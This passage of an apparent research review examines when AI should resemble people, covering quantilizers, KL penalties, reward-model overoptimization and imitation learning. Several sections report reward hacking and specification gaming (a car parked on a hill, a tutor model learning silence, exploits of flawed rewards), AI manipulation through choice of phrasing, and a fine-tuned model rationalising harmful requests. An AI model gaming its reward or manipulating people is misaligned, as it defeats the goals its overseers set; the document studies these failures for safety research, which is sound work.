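Another reason Ying and colleagues give is that some questions have no correct answer apart from people's judgement. They took 30 items from each of nine AI tests, on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and social support, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. The official answer to one item is that it is unsupportive to say "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Whether a remark sounds supportive depends on how people hear it, so it is hard to see how the official answer could be right and the listeners wrong.

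Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks human-likeness may itself be the goal in parts of ethics. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) starts from the idea that philosophy helps people apply their concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes a principle, compares it with intuitions about particular cases, and revises one or the other until they fit. Advanced AI systems will constantly meet cases that no person has faced, and will have to extend concepts such as honesty to them.

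There may be no objectively correct way to extend one's values to new questions. Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who start with the same values could extend them differently and reach different answers. They might still care whether an AI system extends values the way they would, even if they can't describe that way. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. A sufficiently advanced system will probably be able to do this, but Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is to make the system do it when it could also reason in some other way.

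The most urgent case, in Carlsmith's view, is manipulation. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but nobody has a good account of when emotional rhetoric is. A system that can predict how people will respond to anything it tells them will face this question constantly. It can't always ask them, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Asking may also raise the same problem, because if the system knows that a person would answer "yes" to one phrasing and "no" to another, it determines the answer by choosing the phrasing.

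To apply the test, suppose an alien way of reasoning about ethics served every other aim better than the human way. If moral questions have answers that don't depend on people, "better" could mean closer to those answers, and human-likeness would matter only as a guide to them. If they don't, the alien reasoning could be better only by the standard of what people would endorse after reflection, so human-likeness would be part of what it means to get the answer right. Carlsmith finds the second possibility plausible for at least some of ethics but doesn't try to prove it.

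Matching what people would conclude on reflection is very different from Maia's goal of matching what they do. A system that copied how people treat pigs would copy factory farming, which many people might reject after thinking about it. Behaviour cloning can't directly learn what people would conclude if they reflected for longer than they have, because there is no record of it. The system might not have to reason as people do, since an inhuman method that correctly worked out their conclusions would give the same answers. Carlsmith accepts that somewhat inhuman concepts and reasoning could produce safe behaviour in the cases that matter, which bears on whether safe AI needs human-like motives.

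People also differ in how they reflect, and some have reasoned their way to cruelty. Carlsmith compares asking whose philosophy an AI system should follow to asking whose values it should have, and leaves both questions open. This is a large gap, since "what people would endorse" has no single meaning if they would never agree. The gap matters less where nearly everyone agrees, and Carlsmith notes that it doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. On disputed questions such as the pigs, a system that matched the conclusions one group reached on reflection would have to depart from another's.

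### The costs of resemblance

Systems that copy people also copy their faults. Ying and colleagues would keep racial and gender prejudice out of AI, but they point out that some mental shortcuts help people make good decisions in limited time, and that an accurate model of people has to include their biases. A simulated patient for training psychiatrists should reason as real patients do, but a system that advises the psychiatrist should not. Ying and colleagues see no need for human-like characteristics in systems that predict protein shapes or the weather.

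Human-likeness can also mislead users. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a review of systems that imitate people, collects warnings that users may rely too heavily on a machine that seems human, overestimate its abilities, misjudge who is responsible for its actions, or become emotionally dependent on it. A machine that people trust for its human manner can also deceive them more easily. The review does not measure how common these harms are. Most of them come from seeming human in conversation, so they hardly apply to Maia.

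Simulations can also misrepresent the people they copy. Olteanu and colleagues cite research in which language models portrayed demographic groups as outsiders see them and ignored differences within each group. Better models might correct this, but they would not remove the objection that replacing a group's members with simulations in a study takes away their say in decisions that affect them. Greater accuracy also makes some problems worse. According to *Matilda* (2026), a system called Maia4All can predict an individual chess player's moves from only about 20 of their games, which could let a rival practise against a copy of the player without their consent.

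The test gives an odd result for artificial companions. Someone may prefer a human-like companion to any other machine, however kind or helpful, and still not want human-likeness for itself. If they would lose interest on learning that the companion was not a person, they wanted a person, and the resemblance satisfied them only by misleading them. A user who knows the companion is a machine and still wants it to behave like a person does want human-likeness for itself, as does someone who enjoys the chess engine Maia for its human mistakes.

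Human-likeness is most clearly the goal when the task is to model people, such as predicting a chess player's move or a study participant's choice. It is also the goal in ethical reasoning if people's considered judgement is the only standard, though the AI then has to match their judgement rather than their conduct. It is not the goal for AI teammates, assistants and tools, because their users would gladly give up the resemblance for better help.

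## Optimising while staying close to human behaviour

An assistant's resemblance to people can protect its users, even though they may not care about the resemblance itself. A reward that leaves out something important does the most damage when a system finds an action its designers never considered, and people seldom take such actions. Designers can therefore let the system optimise the reward but limit how far its behaviour departs from what people do.

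### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this compromise in 2015 as the "quantilizer". As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer picks a random action from the top few per cent of some distribution, such as the actions a person might take. The designers choose a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and works down from the top until the actions it has covered account for a fraction q of what people would do. It then samples from those actions in the proportions that people would. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

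Write D(a) for the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. Restricting human behaviour to a fraction q of itself multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

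The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be with a person in charge. With q = 0.01, if people take an action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. The designers don't have to know what the harm is, because the bound holds for every possible c. Taylor also showed that no other policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

The guarantee depends on how good the recorded human behaviour is. Suppose one recorded trip in 200 goes through town at 100 km/h, and the score rewards faster trips. The 100 km/h trips make up half of the fastest 1%, so a car that samples from that 1% (q = 0.01) drives through town at that speed on half of its trips.

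MIRI also lists repeated decisions as a weakness. A car that quantilizes ten decisions separately, with q = 0.1 each time, could carry out a particular harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as often as a driver would. Quantilizing over whole trips limits the factor to 10, but requires knowing how likely people are to drive each complete trip.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization is the best choice. He divides the true value of an action into the score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. For example, if people lose 0.1 points on average through the hidden part, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 1 point. It is therefore guaranteed to do as well as imitation if it raises the written score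 by at least 0.9. If the hidden part can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If its harm is limited but its benefit is not, either imitation or plain maximisation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, so the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat ordinary imitation only at making a one-legged figure hop, and only with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

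### A price on departing from people

The KL penalty that developers of language models use is a softer limit. If π₀ is the reference policy, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ R(a) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

β sets the price of departing from the reference. (In Ziebart's model of human choice, a large β meant reliable pursuit of reward. Here a large β means weak pursuit.) *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so R(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

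π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( R(a)/β )

The system starts from human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the drivers go 54 km/h 70% of the time and 50 km/h otherwise, and the reward falls by one point per minute on a 10 km trip. With β = 1, the car goes 54 km/h about 85% of the time. It never goes 100 km/h because no driver did, so that speed starts with a probability of zero, which multiplication can't change.

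Trouble starts when the human probability is tiny but not zero. Suppose people would stumble on some exploit once in a million times, and it earns 20 points more than anything else. With β = 1, the odds of the exploit against everything else are

10⁻⁶ × e²⁰ ≈ 485 to 1

The system therefore uses the exploit about 99.8% of the time. This raises the KL divergence by about ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 and the reward by about 20, so the net score is higher with the exploit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would use the exploit at most once in 10,000 times, however many points the exploit earned.

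Raising β to 2 cuts the exploit's frequency to about 2%, but to choose β, the designers would have to know roughly how much reward an exploit might earn. Limiting the range of rewards is more dependable. If rewards must fall between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, no action can become more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as it was under the reference.

The form of the penalty also matters. In the blog post *when to use quantilization*, Carey warns that a system that maximises a plain mixture of reward and human likelihood may settle on a single action. That action might carry all of the hidden harm. A KL penalty avoids this in principle because it also rewards the system for spreading probability across actions, though in the example above one action still gets 99.8% of the probability.

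### When more optimisation makes things worse

Researchers measured the effect of straying from the reference before they had much theory for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled pairs of answers using its "gold" scores, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained language models to increase the smaller models' scores. During this last stage, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and later fell.

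Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the results, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model:

- d(a − b d), when the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score
- d(a − b ln d), for reinforcement learning

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the first formula peaks at a divergence of 6.25 and is back to zero at 25. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000, which corresponds to a divergence of about 10 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

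They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so the penalty helped about as much as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

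A newer result addresses how far a system should go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of answers, a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, and the policy may move K nats from the reference. The improvement in true value is then at most

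σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Beyond a certain point, the data cannot support any gain from a larger K. If every answer suited every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would justify a budget of about 13.3 nats, and collecting ten times as many would add only 2.3 nats. In experiments judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

However, a policy's distance from the reference doesn't show whether it is exploiting its reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that distance can at most put an upper limit on the gap between the learned score and the true one. A policy may move far from the reference harmlessly, for instance by changing its style, while a much smaller change may be enough to exploit the reward.

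### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

How much a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, but are no more useful than the reference policy.

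A policy can gain reward by very occasionally producing an answer with a huge error. In the table below, a policy adds about 10 points to its average reward by using answers whose error exceeds t. The reference model produces such an answer with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Error exploited, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
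|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, a policy can reach the same reward with less and less KL divergence by relying on larger and rarer errors, while with the light tail the divergence needed stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty eventually produces policies of arbitrarily high true value.

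Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. A search for strings of text with unusually high reward found one, but using it 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The models were small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the models' errors were unrelated to true value. Their theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training might not find them. Limiting the reward removes this danger, as it does for the exploit worth 20 points.

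### An anchor that only predicts people

So far π₀ has stood for what people actually do, but developers have only a model that predicts this. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty is much weaker when π₀ is such a model.

Staying close to a predictor of human behaviour doesn't guarantee staying close to people, because training the predictor keeps only the forward divergence small. Suppose no driver goes 90 km/h, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. A car that matches the predictor receives no penalty, although its reverse divergence from the drivers is infinite.

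Cohen and colleagues prove that more data hardly helps to solve this problem, even for an idealised predictor that considers every model of people that a computer could run. This predictor gives a model a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ if its program is n bits long. For any model of a person, there is a rival that behaves identically until a particular event first happens, and maximises reward from then on. Suppose the rival's program is 50 bits longer. It starts with 2⁻⁵⁰ of the original's weight and keeps that share however much data arrives before the event, because until then the two make the same predictions. Once the event happens, a system can follow the rival for the rest of its existence while diverging from the predictor by a total of at most 50 × ln 2, or about 35 nats. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0035 nats per token.

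As data accumulates, some simple events that had never happened do happen, but there are always others that haven't. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. The theorem matters for safety only where obtaining nearly maximal reward is dangerous, which they argue is plausible for very capable agents. The theorem also concerns a predictor that no real computer could run.

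They therefore looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher's side with reinforcement learning. The reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The teacher had a fixed budget of KL divergence from the original Mixtral for each 256-token conversation.

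With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence brought a steady reward. The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher established mutual silence only some of the time. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

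A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher in the experiment was within 10 nats of the predictor but further than that from people. The experiment supports their claim that reinforcement learning can push a predictor into simple behaviour that people avoid. Their argument also depends on reward-maximising behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test.

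The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference. If the imitator's candidate models include the true one, it never takes an action with a higher probability than the person would, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model, and the system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

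### Other ways to measure the distance

Another remedy is to change how closeness to human behaviour is measured. Total variation distance would be a poor choice. Cohen and colleagues show that when this distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the usual penalty. It normally compares the actions that two policies take in a given state, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of state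 and action, written μ. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ_π ‖ μ₀) = E[ μ_π/μ₀ − 1 ], averaged over what the new policy does

χ² divergence grows in proportion to the ratio of the two frequencies, whereas KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. The penalty is λ times the square root of χ², where λ sets its strength. For the one-in-a-million exploit, raising its probability by one percentage point adds 0.2 points of reward but, with λ = 1, also adds about 10 to the penalty. The system would make the exploit more likely only if it were worth about 1,000 points instead of 20.

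They prove that if the written reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy, a penalty of this kind gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. Their experiments compared true reward under different penalties (higher is better, and the first and third rows are in thousands):

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
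| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the language model, comparing actions and comparing states are equivalent, so only the switch to χ² makes a difference, and it is small. The largest improvement is in glucose control, where the usual penalty was no better than leaving the reference policy unchanged. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess that strength, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths.

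In October 2026, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reported an approach that replaces the single distance with lower and upper limits on each answer's likelihood under a reference model. The reward came from checks of whether an answer obeyed instructions. Without the lower limit, the share of instructions obeyed rose from about 22% to 43%, but the rating for answer quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the answers shrank to about a fifth of their former length. Without the upper limit, the answers grew longer and more predictable, and quality fell to 3.51. An answer can be too likely to be good, much as a chess program that always plays the most common human move is unlike any human player. Instruction following and quality both improved only when both limits were used.

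### Diplomacy

In all of these failures, the wrong behaviour earns the highest reward. The KL penalty has less to correct when the reward is sound but leaves some choices open. Under the penalty's formula, the system chooses between two actions with equal reward in the same proportions as people do, however small β is. For example, a car rewarded only for arriving safely could drive on either side of the road if every other car did the same, but even a light penalty makes it use the side that people use.

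The board game Diplomacy has many conventions like this. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and need one another's help to win them. An agent called DORA, which learned without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent, Diplodocus, with a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitates human players. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. Diplodocus models the other players as staying fairly close to human habits, each to a different degree. Its own penalty is weaker, so it can depart further from those habits to gain reward.

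The researchers entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. The two versions had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating of all participants.

The penalty can also make a program's play more human-like. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in earlier work, planning with a KL penalty predicted people's moves at least as accurately as a clone did, while playing much better. People plan ahead in Diplomacy, so a program that plans while staying close to human play may resemble them more than one that only copies their moves.

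### Driving with half an hour of human data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the idea to simulated cars. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and scored 0 otherwise. The cars trained with copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 60 years of driving. A penalty kept each car's behaviour close to that of a model that had learned to imitate human drivers from as little as 30 minutes of recordings.

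The researchers then placed the cars among recorded human traffic and compared them with cars trained without the penalty, and with a leading imitation system called SMART:

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

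The imitator drove most like people, but caused more than twice as many collisions as the cars trained with the penalty. The penalty also had a drawback, since those cars left the road more often. In traffic made up of their own copies, they completed 97% of trips without an accident, the same as cars trained by self-play alone, so driving more like people didn't reduce the reward they earned there.

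Without the penalty, the cars finished in 3.8 seconds of simulated time on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with it, and they squeezed through narrow gaps where cars with the penalty waited. They were typically 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded human driver along the road, and the penalty reduced this to 5.6 metres. The penalty also made the remaining collisions milder. The share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23% to 2%.

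Cornelisse and colleagues used the forward KL divergence, which left the collision penalty to discourage rare acts that no human driver would commit. The test was also flawed because recorded drivers can't react and sometimes hit a car that has done nothing wrong. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Nobody has tried these cars on real roads.

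The trained cars drove much better than the clone, even though the penalty kept them close to its behaviour. Training on reward evidently corrected some of the clone's mistakes, but Cornelisse and colleagues don't yet know how, or how bad a clone can be before the method stops working.

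## Can copying match or exceed human ability?

In the simulated driving, copying alone fell short of copying combined with reward. Researchers disagree about whether copying alone must fall short. Silver and Sutton argue that human data limits what a system can learn, and Byrnes argues that an imitator can't go far beyond what people already know. An imitator may also do much worse than the person it copies, because its mistakes can lead it into situations that person never faced.

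### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a car trained to copy recorded drivers chooses correctly on 99% of steps while it is in the middle of its lane. On the other 1% it drifts to the kerb. All the recordings come from the middle of the lane, so the car has no example of how to steer back. In the worst case, everything it does from then on is wrong.

| Steps in the trip | Average mistakes if the car recovers at once | Average mistakes if it never recovers |
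|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |

Doubling a short trip doubles the number of mistakes in the middle column but nearly quadruples it in the last. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind. Let J be the total cost of a trip, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If a copy errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations, then over T steps

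J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

With 1% error and 100 steps, T²ε is 100. No car can lose more than that in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. For some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of the number of steps, so a tighter proof couldn't remove the square in general.

More recordings of good driving may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a person playing a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. The clone kept falling off however many laps they recorded, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), asks the demonstrator about the situations the learner gets itself into:

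1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and have the demonstrator say what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. Add these answers to the recordings and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a test.

After enough rounds, the limit becomes

J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant

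ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 2, the 100 in the example falls to 2 plus the constant. If a single mistake can ruin the whole trip, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one.

In the kart game, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The player almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. Ross and colleagues also tried *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the demonstrator. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's players also got stuck in the early rounds, but they then learned from the program's answers how to get out.

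### When a longer task costs nothing extra

DAgger needs a demonstrator who will keep answering questions. For years, theoretical results suggested that quadratic growth in error could not be avoided without one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that ordinary cloning can often avoid it too, if training minimises the usual logarithmic loss instead of the number of wrong actions.

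Their proof looks at whole trips. Until the car and the driver first choose differently, they are in exactly the same situations. The chance that they differ somewhere on a trip is therefore the same whether we count over the driver's trips or the car's, so nothing compounds when the car takes over. For a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation, training on n recorded trips limits the shortfall in reward to

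J(driver) − J(car) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. (J now stands for total reward.) R is the most reward a trip can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. With a million policies, 10,000 recorded trips and δ of 1%, the car loses at most 1.5% of R, whether a trip has 100 steps or 100,000.

Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, and a car that errs on 1% of steps is still likely to go wrong on a long trip. But longer trips also contain more examples, and if the same rule applies at every step, training with the logarithmic loss can use them to reduce the error per step.

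This result depends on several conditions. If every step can earn a point, R grows in proportion to the length of the trip, and so does the shortfall. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the length, and Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method avoids this, even one that consults the demonstrator. The learner must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. When it can't, as with the robot that couldn't stack blocks as fast as a person, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can again grow with length. These errors are avoidable in principle, but no efficient algorithm can reduce them beyond a certain point.

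Language models minimise this loss and pick each token from a fixed list, so the favourable result applies at least roughly to them. The same reasoning does not extend to robots.

### Why steering is harder than writing

A model trained to copy people can match a discrete choice exactly, such as the next word, but can only approximate a continuous one, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors in continuous actions can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error of 0.001 degrees that grows by 10% at every step reaches almost 14 degrees after 100 steps.

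The main theorem holds even for a surprisingly simple task, in which the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that it damps out disturbances by itself. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator, who keeps that world steady but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator, and a learner that does imitate risks destabilising the world it is in. In a simulation built on this idea, applying no control worked better than every learned policy tested.

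The theorem covers any method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and that more complicated policies can avoid the bound in stable systems.

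Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explained why two practices already common in robotics help. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out the whole sequence before observing again. In a stable system, a slightly wrong policy causes problems by reacting to its own deviations, and chunking gives the system time to settle between reactions.

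Their other remedy is for systems that stay steady only under the demonstrator's control. Engineers add random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions while recording, so that the data includes recoveries from small errors. This has the same purpose as DAgger, but nobody has to answer questions about the learner's mistakes. It worked reliably on a simulated humanoid, whereas DAgger could suffer because its early policies were so poor that they led to unhelpful situations.

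How well copying works depends heavily on the choice of policy. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain cloning of one action at a time succeeded in an average of 0.5% of attempts across 51 robot manipulation tasks. The best of five improved versions reached 9.8%, and for their main experiments the researchers switched to policies that predict sequences of actions.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

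For language models, the dispute is more about handling new rules than about drifting off course. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, using a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate real streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

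| Test under the new rule | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures measure problems solved, and the street figures measure correct steps. Fine-tuning made the model worse at every version of the new task, while reinforcement learning made it better. In new cities with the same rules, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

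Even so, reinforcement learning depended on imitation here. The "before" model had already had some fine-tuning. Without it, the model's answers rambled so much that they yielded no usable reward, and every attempt at reinforcement learning failed. Too much fine-tuning was also harmful, because reinforcement learning couldn't undo it.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, October 2025) traced much of the gap to training instructions that never changed. The experiments used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of puzzles, but none when the instructions asked for numbers instead. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old words, the model solved 93%. It could still play, but had learned to ignore a part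 of the prompt that had always been the same.

So they varied the instructions during training, and separately added written reasoning to the demonstrations:

| Training of the Qwen model | Sokoban with numbered moves | Sokoban with a larger grid and two boxes | Cards counting 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Varied instructions, answers only | 89% | 9% | 7% |
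| Fixed instructions, with reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| Varied instructions, with reasoning | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 10% | 80% |

Varying the instructions solved the problem with renamed moves but barely improved results on the card test that Chu and colleagues had used. Improving those results required adding reasoning. With both changes, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all three tests.

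The reasoning came from another Qwen model that had itself been trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. Imitation therefore passed on a method found by optimising reward, so this result should not be counted as a win for copying people. The study's own reinforcement learning was also not very strong, since a Llama model trained that way solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

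Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, added in April 2026 that some earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, it was better at mathematics but hardly better, or worse, at other things. Over eight passes, its scores on several other subjects dipped and then climbed past where they had started. The content of the demonstrations mattered at least as much:

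| Demonstrations | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Model-written reasoning and solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Model-written reasoning about a simple number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

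Training on the human solutions gave the worst results. These solutions were short and often skipped steps, so the result mostly reflects what people bother to write down rather than their ability. Training on reasoning about a number game helped with science. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because the model picked up habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Small models didn't manage this. One with 1.7 billion parameters copied the length of the reasoning but gained little or nothing.

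The same habits made the models less safe. After training on the reasoning, the large model more often rationalised answering harmful requests, for instance on the grounds that the purpose was educational. Ren and colleagues found this in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 6.3% before either kind of training.

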